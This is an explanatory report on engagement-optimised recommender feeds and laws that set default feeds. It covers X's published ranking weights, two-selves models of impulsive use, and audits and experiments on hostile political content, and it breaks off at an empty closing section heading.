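# Engagement optimisation in recommender systems: the evidence of harm to users and the laws that set the default feed

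## What is engagement optimisation, and what is a default-setting mandate?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts, videos or accounts to follow. Social media feeds are the best-known example, but streaming services, news sites and online shops use recommender systems too. On most large platforms, the order depends on how likely the user is to click, like, comment on, share or keep watching an item. These recorded actions are called engagement, and engagement optimisation means ranking items to maximise predicted engagement.

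Researchers and litigants have linked engagement optimisation to harms ranging from lost sleep to political hostility, and legislators have responded. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, says that legislators in 35 US states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024. Some laws and proposals include a default-setting mandate, a legal requirement about which feed, ranking goal or limit applies unless the user or a parent changes it.

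### How a platform builds a feed

Moehring and colleagues describe four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then picks out candidates that might interest the user. This step has to be quick and crude because the stock can run to billions of items. Next, the platform scores every candidate and sorts them by score. Finally, it adjusts the order for other reasons, such as keeping one author from filling the screen.

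For each request, X's "For You" feed gathers a few thousand candidate posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the user, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted walk-through of the code X published in August 2026. The system selects 15 extra posts because some fail visibility checks after the ranking. One part of the system supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another finds posts that fit the user's recent activity from accounts the user doesn't follow.

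Scoring starts with predictions. A machine-learning model takes in data about the item and the user, such as whether the user has liked this author before and what similar users did with similar posts. For each candidate it then estimates the probability that this user will like it, the probability that this user will reply, and so on through a list of actions. On X the list has about sixty entries. A formula called the value model turns the predictions into one number:

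score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Data can show whether a predicted probability is accurate, but not whether a weight is correct, because the weight is the platform's decision about what it wants more of. Some platforms have a neural network produce the score directly. This hides the weights, but the platform still makes that decision. As Moehring and colleagues explain, it first assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour, and the network learns from those values.

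An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10, and must rank two posts for one user. Post A is a friend's useful advice on mending a bicycle, and Post B is a provocative remark about cyclists.

| Predicted response | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
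| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Share | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Engagement score | | | 0.20 | | 0.39 |
| User would call it worth their time | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score with the added term | | | 0.80 | | 0.59 |

B scores higher on engagement alone, 0.39 to 0.20, although the user is more than twice as likely to like A. Almost all of B's lead comes from comments. If the platform had weighted the three actions equally, at 1 each, A would have ranked first, with 0.115 to B's 0.10.

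The last two rows add a prediction of whether the user, if asked, would call the post worth their time. With a weight of 1 on that prediction, A leads by 0.80 to 0.59. A moves ahead once the weight passes 0.475, so engagement can stay in the formula without determining which post ranks first. Both versions of the formula are equally personalised and algorithmic, and they differ only in their goal. Much of the argument about regulation goes wrong by treating personalisation, the use of an algorithm and the algorithm's goal as the same thing.

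### The weights X has published

Platforms usually keep their real weights secret. The main exception is X, which published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, when it was still Twitter. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* relayed a reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75. Twitter then replaced these figures. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. A reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a like when the model gave both the same probability.

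Those numbers are now history. X released new code in January 2026, after Elon Musk, its owner, had promised an update every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) recorded. The early releases held mostly a demonstration version of the model. The working weights came on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed them:

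| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights in X's code multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, not counts of what other people have done. Readers of the code quickly but wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note the next day to explain the mistake. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If, for illustration, the probabilities were 2% for a like and 0.002% for a report, the like would add 0.01 to the score and the report would subtract about 0.005.

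The list also shows that engagement optimisation comes in degrees. X subtracts points for posts it expects the user to reject. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* praised the 2023 formula for doing this, because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they do not want. It also welcomed the lack of any sign that Twitter predicted passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post. But the August 2026 code adds 0.004 points for every second the model expects the user to linger. By JOPR's conversion, 125 seconds are worth as much as one like the model is certain the user will give.

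In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger, because angry replies count as replies (404 Media, *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*, 2026). He said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude after X increased the weight of the reply prediction for friends' posts. His account deserves some caution because he is describing his own product. He also called the increase fifteenfold, but the published code adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, which makes it fourfold. Still, the mechanism he describes is the one in the bicycle example.

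Published weights soon go out of date. According to Mick, who follows each release of the code, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by early December 2026, and the penalty for "not interested" had grown in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute on the January release, doubted that partial code would bring much clarity, in part because the role of X's AI model Grok remained obscure. The August release filled many gaps, but outsiders still cannot tell from a table of weights which posts the trained model expects people to reply to, so they have to look at what the feed shows.

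### Why platforms rank this way

X is unusual in publishing its weights, but other platforms use similar formulas. In *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, a talk for the Integrity Institute, Shiffman says that Facebook predicts likes, comments and shares; TikTok predicts likes, comments and watching; and YouTube predicts clicks and watch time and also uses surveys. The institute's members have worked on safety at social media companies.

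Advertising is the obvious reason to optimise for engagement. A platform funded by advertising earns more when more people spend more time on it, and their activity produces data that improve ad targeting, which strengthens the incentive. But the link between ranking and revenue is looser than critics often assume. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey by academic and industry researchers, points out that even advertising-funded services often choose content and advertisements with separate systems that pursue separate goals. Subscription services need customers to renew, and current recommender designs struggle to optimise for outcomes that far ahead.

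That difficulty with distant outcomes seems at least as important as the advertising. Companies test a change to the ranking by giving some users the new version, keeping others on the old one, and comparing a few headline metrics. A short test detects changes in clicks and minutes better than it detects regret. If a change raised watch time by 2% in its first fortnight but led some users to delete the app the following spring, the test would show only the gain. Moehring and colleagues note that companies reward product teams for short-term gains of this kind. Reducing variety in the feed may also hold attention better today but wear people out over months. The group recommends holdout experiments, which keep some users off a change for a year or longer so that slow effects have time to appear.

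Engagement data is also easier to collect, which gives platforms another reason to optimise for it. Every scroll and tap produces some, while answers to a question such as "Was this worth your time?" come only from the few users who receive a survey and complete it. Platforms can train a model to predict how other users would have answered, as with the 0.60 and 0.20 in the example, but these predictions are based on much less data than predictions of likes. Shiffman warns that where the company rewards engagement, a team that accepts these drawbacks must also stop colleagues from accidentally undoing its work.

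### Ranking and the rest of the app

Ranking determines which items appear and in what order. Infinite scroll keeps the feed from ending by loading more items whenever the user nears the bottom. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, and notifications prompt people to return. All four may increase the time people spend on a platform, and lawsuits and news reports often describe them together as "the algorithm", but a platform can change one without changing the others. For example, it could use infinite scroll in a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, or end an engagement-ranked feed after thirty posts.

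The boundary is not always clear, because a recommender system often picks the video that autoplay starts and the event that triggers a notification, so changing the ranking goal would change those features as well. The distinction still matters a great deal when interpreting evidence. If teenagers sleep better once they turn notifications off at night, that is little evidence of how the platform should rank posts. Stray and colleagues point out more generally that the effects of social media depend on many design decisions besides the selection of content, and that what recommenders do is hard to separate from what users create, seek out and share.

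### Four kinds of default

Legislators and their advisers have arrived at four main ways of setting a default.

The most familiar mandated default is the unpersonalised feed, which is ranked without data about the user's past behaviour. Such a feed can still be ranked purely by engagement, as a list of the most-liked posts in the country is. A chronological feed is the usual candidate, but its contents reflect whom the user follows, so whether it counts as unpersonalised depends on how a law treats that choice. Not every service has a chronological version. Newest-first order makes little sense for a film library, and a platform without a "follow" button has no followed accounts to draw from.

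A mandate can instead keep personalisation but change its goal. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to set minors' feeds by default to serve long-term user value, roughly what people want from a service on reflection, and to use an unpersonalised feed where they know too little about the user to do so. For countries outside the United States, they extend this default to users of all ages. This approach lets platforms keep using what they know about the user, as in the bicycle example, where adding one term was enough. But somebody has to name the goal and measure it, and Stray and colleagues ask what social media should optimise for if not engagement. An unpersonalised default lets legislators avoid that question, which may be a good part of its appeal.

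Other mandates require platforms to switch personalisation off for minors unless a parent consents. A child may start with the same feed as under an ordinary unpersonalised default, but a parent, rather than the child, decides whether to personalise it. The platform must therefore work out who is a minor and who is that minor's parent.

Unlike all of these, a default time limit restricts only the amount of use and leaves the ranking unchanged. After a set period, such as an hour, the app stops or asks the user to make a deliberate decision to continue.

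A default-setting mandate keeps both feeds available but leaves the engagement-ranked one off until someone chooses it. This is weaker than a ban, which removes the option whatever the user or parent would prefer, either by forbidding platforms to offer the engagement-ranked feed or by forbidding anyone under a certain age to have an account. It is stronger than a right to opt out, which only requires the platform to provide an alternative somewhere in its settings and leaves the engagement-ranked feed on for everyone who never looks for that alternative.

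### What a mandate has to assume

The case for such a mandate depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that ranking for engagement causes harm, that the feed or limit replacing it does less harm, and that the default is the right place to intervene.

The claim that ranking causes harm is narrower than the claim that social media does. A survey showing that heavy users of an app are unhappier cannot support the narrower claim, even if the app made them unhappy, because the cause might be the messages, the time spent or the other people on the app. Supporting it requires comparing similar people who use the same app under different rankings. Such comparisons are scarce for children and teenagers, the group the public worries about most. Moehring and colleagues, who argue for regulation, concede that too little research on this group has traced harms to specific elements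 of platform design, such as the optimisation of recommender systems.

Even if there were solid proof that engagement optimisation harms users, any replacement would still have to be judged on its own record. Newest-first ordering rewards whoever posts most often, which encourages spam. The quality of a feed optimised for survey answers depends on the quality of the surveys. When a time limit closes one app, the user may go to bed or open another.

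The case for a default-setting mandate depends partly on how users behave. If nearly everyone switches back to the old feed within a week, the mandate achieves little beyond making people tap a few extra times. If the users most at risk switch back soonest, the average result may look encouraging even though the mandate has failed them. Supporters also have to show that a well-designed choice screen would not work as well, because a default slightly inconveniences every user who was content with the old feed.

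Each kind of mandate relies on these claims to a different degree. An unpersonalised default addresses the harm only if personalised ranking causes it. A default that changes the ranking goal addresses the harm only if the goal causes it, so it would not help if any personalised feed did the same damage, whatever its goal. A time limit can work whether or not ranking causes harm, provided that long hours on the app are themselves harmful and that the limit shortens them.

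## Why would people engage with things they do not value?

If ranking for engagement harms people, they must be spending time on things that leave them worse off than they could have been. Economists have reason to doubt this because they usually assume that people choose what they prefer. This assumption lets them infer people's preferences from behaviour, and they call these revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked.

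Engagement ranking depends on the same assumption. According to Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design*, the reasoning for YouTube is that users want to spend the time they spend watching videos, and that what they want is best for them. The main theory of how engagement ranking could do harm is based on the opposite premise, that people do not always want to spend the time they do.

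### Crisps at a party

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who finds a bowl of crisps in front of her and soon eats nearly all of them. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because she may love crisps or may be hoping that the host will move them out of reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would be a safer guess. A well-meaning host who assumes that she wants more crisps because she ate the first ones can make matters worse for her.

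Like that host, the platform in their model wants to make users happy but can see only how long they stay. Any harm therefore comes from misreading users rather than from greed, so a platform without advertising could make the same mistake.

The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all.

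In a simplified case, impulse alone carries the user from item to item, with probability p each time. She sees the first item for certain, the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + p + p² + …, which equals 1/(1 − p). Here are two invented feeds:

| | Feed X | Feed Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going on after each item (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
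| Expected number of items | 2 | 10 |
| Value of each item to the reflective self | +1 | −0.2 |
| Expected welfare | +2 | −2 |

A platform that compared the feeds by the number of items viewed would choose Y, where the user views five times as many. Each item in Y does little harm, but the user sees ten of them.

In the full model, a user would foresee the loss from Feed Y (−2) and never open the app. The example therefore fits people who misjudge how long they will stay, or who open the app without deciding to, perhaps because a friend sent them a video.

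### When more engagement means less welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a feed by three quantities. The value, v, is what an average item gives the user while she is still interested. The span, q, is the probability after each item that her interest continues. They call the third quantity, p, moreishness. They also include W, the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.

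A visit then has two phases. The user first sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, each worth v − W. Her interest then runs out, but impulse keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing her W. This gives:

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the welfare formula gives a negative number, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. A higher q lengthens the session with items she still wants, and a higher p lengthens it with items she doesn't. Session length alone cannot tell a platform which has happened. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, raising moreishness has these effects:

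| Moreishness (p) | Expected session length | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

If a team tested these versions in order, engagement would triple and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. They compare the collapse to going "cold turkey", as when a very heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

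In the table, a user who forecasts correctly never falls below zero, so she loses only the 4 units she could have had. Visits can leave her worse off on average than staying away only if she misjudges them or arrives without choosing to.

Their more general result applies to any range of content. If the feed with the most engagement is not the feed with the most welfare, the first either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. The second possibility can occur without any impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos raises engagement but wastes the viewer's time if one short video would have done.

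They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if nothing on a platform is very moreish and all items have similar value. In a feed like the one in the table, if p never exceeded 0.05 and every value lay within 0.05 of 3, the user would lose less than 0.4 of her 4 units to engagement optimisation. Gripping content can also be better content, in which case engagement and welfare rise together at first and then diverge.

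Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to ask whether users can train their feeds by ignoring what tempts them. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer who distracts her. Suppose the singer would keep her listening for ten minutes at a time and calm music for four. A platform that maximises listening then does better by playing calm music only if she refuses the singer more than 60% of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for a benefit that comes only later, so only users who look far enough ahead succeed. Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes the task much easier.

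### Fast and slow choices

The theory assumes that quick behaviour differs from considered preference, and that a recommender can learn the difference. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this with choices that favour a person's own group, a bias many people would disown.

Participants chose four films from a set of 42, each recommended by a named stranger. The names signalled race and gender, but the researchers assigned them at random, so they carried no information about the films. Some participants had five minutes, were warned that this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty. The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and compared how the two ranked films for the same people.

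| Advantage for films recommended by the participant's own group | Unrushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (981 people): chance of being chosen | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Experiment 1: position in the trained ranking | about 1 slot | 2.7 slots |
| Experiment 2 (753 white men): chance of being chosen | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 2: position in the trained ranking | 1.9 slots | 3.3 slots |

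The first experiment fits the theory, although Agan and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the name mattered only under time pressure. The unrushed effect was borderline (p < 0.10), which is weak evidence that the name mattered there too. The second experiment fits less well. Neither effect on choices differed reliably from zero, and the rushed effect was the smaller of the two, yet the recommender trained on rushed choices showed more favouritism. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices and so makes a faint bias easier to detect. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the order of the two conditions flipped between the choices and the recommendations.

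They also had 662 Facebook users in the United States share their screens and rate the posts from people among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Facebook placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 slots higher than other posts the user had rated equally. Among 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 slots. They detected no gap in People You May Know, the list of suggested friends, where users report choosing more deliberately.

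For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions and comments. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts these users rated highest, 50.5% of the ten Facebook showed first, and 59.9% of the ten they had most recently responded to. Facebook therefore ranked own-group posts higher than users' stated preferences would suggest, but lower than their behaviour would suggest.

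This is decent evidence that a recommender can infer the wrong preferences from people's behaviour. The Facebook comparison is less controlled than the laboratory one, because a list of posts and a list of possible friends differ in many ways besides how quickly people choose. The study measured favouritism, not whether people felt worse after using Facebook.

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) summarised an essay by the pseudonymous writer Literal Banana, who argues that priming, nudges and most "cognitive biases" are not real. This criticism applies more to Agan and colleagues, who rely on research into automatic behaviour, than to the two-selves model, which assumes only that people sometimes continue past the point where they would have chosen to stop.

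### Separating temptation from lasting value

If clicks mix impulse with considered preference, a platform might be able to separate the two. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two scores for each user, one for enrichment (the value the user gets from it) and one for temptation (its immediate pull). They assume enrichment influences people more when they rate an item afterwards than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection.

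Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a gossip clip has 3 and 9. Enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, and temptation has the reverse. The documentary then scores 3.5 as a choice and 6.5 as a rating, while the clip scores 7.5 and 4.5. The user watches the clip but would rate the documentary higher. A platform that knew the weights could work back from 3.5 and 6.5 to the original 8 and 2, but in practice it has to estimate the weights too.

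Recommending the most enriching item would not be enough, because the user may not choose it. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their recommender therefore accounts for how likely the user is to choose an item and what she would do otherwise. Whether a recommendation does harm also depends on that alternative. Cat videos that would keep a student from revising can still do some good for a person who would otherwise be gambling. In the researchers' simulations, a recommender trained on clicks served users better than one trained on ratings when the alternatives off the platform were worse.

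The new recommender beat its rivals in every test reported, but the researchers assumed much of what they needed to show. In one test, they simulated users who behaved as their model predicts. In another, they used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. They also say that the method suits YouTube or Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

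### The case for trusting what people do

People give up part of their evening to watch a documentary but give up nothing by telling a survey that they want one, which is a good reason to take behaviour seriously. Technology companies have plenty of behavioural evidence to cite. *Revealed and Stated Preferences*, a blog essay, quotes the analyst Ben Thompson's view that what Facebook's users do is a far more powerful indicator than what they say. The essay concedes that users ask for a feed without an algorithm but scroll more when the feed has one. Even *Compass* (2026), a paper about bringing feeds into line with stated preferences, accepts that feeds based on behaviour retain users longer than chronological ones.

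In the two-selves model, sessions can lengthen while welfare falls, so longer use does not show that users are better off. The model is a weaker answer to the argument from repeat visits, because people who know what a visit will be like and still come back must expect to gain from it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. But it makes no precise welfare claims, because different reasons for the same choice can have different implications for welfare.

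There is also evidence that personalisation helps people. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment in which Donnelly and co-authors found that personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over showing everyone the same bestseller list, though the gains were uneven. This counts against replacing a personalised feed with a list of popular items, but it doesn't show that the personalised feed should optimise for engagement.

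Surveys can also mislead, because people may report what they wish they liked. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper on language models, notes in its review of the economics literature that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults found feeds based on stated preferences more satisfying and more socially appropriate. But part of their task was to design ideal feeds for imaginary people, which would likely lead them to favour ideals.

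Agan and colleagues have good reason to think that participants in their study were not hiding a bias. The participants did not know that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it. To hide a bias, they would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group. The same argument would not work for a question with an obviously flattering answer, such as whether someone prefers news to gossip.

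The model cannot resolve this objection, because surveys could be inaccurate even if clicks are misleading. But some behaviour reveals a conflict without a survey. Anwar and colleagues cite research on the DVD rental service Quickflix, where customers queued films in one order and watched them in another. Both orders were real choices, so revealed preference alone cannot establish which one reflects what customers valued.

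Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences a person holds on reflection as the "actual" ones. They acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, and none of their theorems justifies giving the reflective set priority.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which we have spontaneously, and second-order desires, which we endorse on reflection. An addict who tries to quit and fails is acting on a desire he rejects, and Brown argues that feeds trained on behaviour frustrate second-order desires in a similar way. But he also grants that some preferences take shape only when somebody asks about them, and that children may be authentic in another sense because they express their desires spontaneously. An hour of silly videos after a hard shift may be good for a person who would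 never defend it in a survey. In that case, the −0.2 in Feed Y could reflect guilt rather than a loss of welfare.

A platform or legislator that doesn't treat users' behaviour as proof of what they value can be accused of paternalism, of deciding for them what is good. Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender adds no outside moral standard and only chooses which of the user's own selves to serve. They suggest letting users pick between it and an engagement-based one, and predict that users would always pick theirs. This assumes that the reflective self does the picking. If users calmly chose the engagement-ranked feed, the model would give no reason to overrule them. In their example of the student who should be revising, the recommender offers her an informational video dull enough to send her back to work, and she might reasonably object if she found out.

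### Finding out how common the problem is

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and welfare can diverge, but they do not measure p, q or v on any real platform. They also say that the misalignment is not universal, and the same formulas can describe a feed on which engagement and welfare rise together. The model leaves out habit formation, which could make overuse worse.

In the model, welfare must eventually fall as sessions get longer if a feed's moreishness exceeds its span, and must eventually rise if the span is greater. A platform could test for this by surveying users after sessions of different lengths. It could also insert a pause in the feed. Users who still want more will mostly continue, while those who were staying only on impulse get a chance to leave, so a large number of departures would suggest high moreishness. Estimating how often real feeds work like Feed Y requires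 this kind of evidence, along with measurements of self-control problems and users' ratings of the posts they see.

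## Do engagement-ranked feeds show more hostile or poorer content?

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers need to compare a person's engagement-ranked feed with what the same person would have seen at the same moment in a different order. A user whose feed is full of insults may follow people who trade them, in which case a chronological feed would be full of insults too. Studies showing that angry posts collect more likes don't rule this out.

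### Two timelines for the same person

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 adults in the United States through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and say they used Twitter several times a week.

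Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the page while it recorded the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked timeline. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements. Participants then judged all the posts, mixed in random order, on what emotions the author expressed, what the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it attacked the author's opponents, and how it made them feel about each side.

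The table shows the difference between the engagement-ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much an outcome typically varies. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

| Outcome | Engagement-ranked minus chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
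| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, Milli and colleagues report that 62% of political posts in the engagement-ranked timeline expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Ranking therefore made hostility about a fifth more common among political posts. But most of the hostility would have remained in a chronological feed, in posts from accounts the participants had chosen to follow.

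The last two rows of the table matter most for the theory that engagement is a poor measure of what people want. Participants valued posts in the engagement-ranked timeline only slightly more than those in the chronological one, and they valued its political posts less, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. Behaviour and stated preference therefore diverged on political posts, while on other subjects the ranking seems to have served people slightly better than chronological order.

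The results look solid for what the study measured. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and the significant findings survived a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The pattern was the same when GPT-4, a language model, labelled the posts in place of the readers. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) also found, in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, that the ranking favoured emotional posts during the same period.

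Twitter's two timelines differed in more than their order, because only the engagement-ranked one could include posts from accounts the user did not follow. Some of the extra anger may have come from those posts, so an engagement-ranked feed limited to followed accounts might have been less angry.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty posts 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts. These posts were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-ranked timeline, and they left readers happier.

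The timeline based on what participants said they wanted was less partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one, but nearly all of the reduction came from dropping posts by participants' political opponents, including attacks on the participants' own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common in both timelines. Participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the timelines.

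Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where people's stated preferences favoured their own racial or religious group less than their engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is a more deliberate preference, which people still express when they have time to think.

When two posts had the same score, the researchers picked the one without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to posts from the reader's own side. With only three possible scores for twenty posts, ties must have been frequent, so the tie-break rule had a lot of influence. This was a simulation with a tiny pool of posts, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from opponents that users would be glad to see.

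### Replies as a possible cause

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided the problem of unequal supply by studying only posts from accounts people followed. In September and October 2024, they collected these posts from 715 US users of X and checked which ones the algorithm promoted into the "For You" feed. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 values that includes caring, tradition and societal security. They compared the results with the values the users said they held.

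Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15), so X tended to pick the posts that matched users' values least. The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and slight for Republicans (−0.04). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a very small positive one for Republicans.

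Users' own behaviour is a likely explanation. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched users' values, but replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), apparently because users reply to argue. X's formula has weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so arguing with a post could lead the algorithm to show the user more posts like it.

That account fits what Nikita Bier said about ragebait, but the evidence for it is limited. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 labelled acts of engagement, from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that share holds for the labelled acts, the finding about replies depends on roughly 65 of them. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. X's weights have also changed since 2023, so the feed they studied may differ from the current one.

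### What hostile posts do to readers

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the amount of hostility in people's feeds to see how this affected them. *Science* published the study in 2025. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They took part in the summer of 2024, during the presidential election campaign.

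A browser extension rearranged participants' "For You" feeds before they appeared on the screen. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

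| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while browsing (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while browsing (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of growing partisan dislike in the United States, which sounds much more dramatic than two degrees on a 100-degree scale. The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the effects were of similar size in opposite directions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, which means few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

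The experiment showed that hostile posts affect readers, but it didn't compare engagement ranking with another way of ranking. Combining it with the Twitter audit gives a very rough estimate of how much ranking contributes. In the audit, engagement ranking raised the hostile share of political posts from 38% to 46%, an increase of about 21%. In the experiment, a similar increase of 23% cooled people's feelings by 2.48 degrees, which suggests that ranking has an effect of a little over two degrees. But going back from 46% to 38% is a cut of about 17%, and a 91% cut in the experiment warmed feelings by only 2.11 degrees, which scales down to about 0.4 degrees. The two studies also defined hostility differently, so the true figure could easily fall outside this range.

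### What a better feed costs the platform

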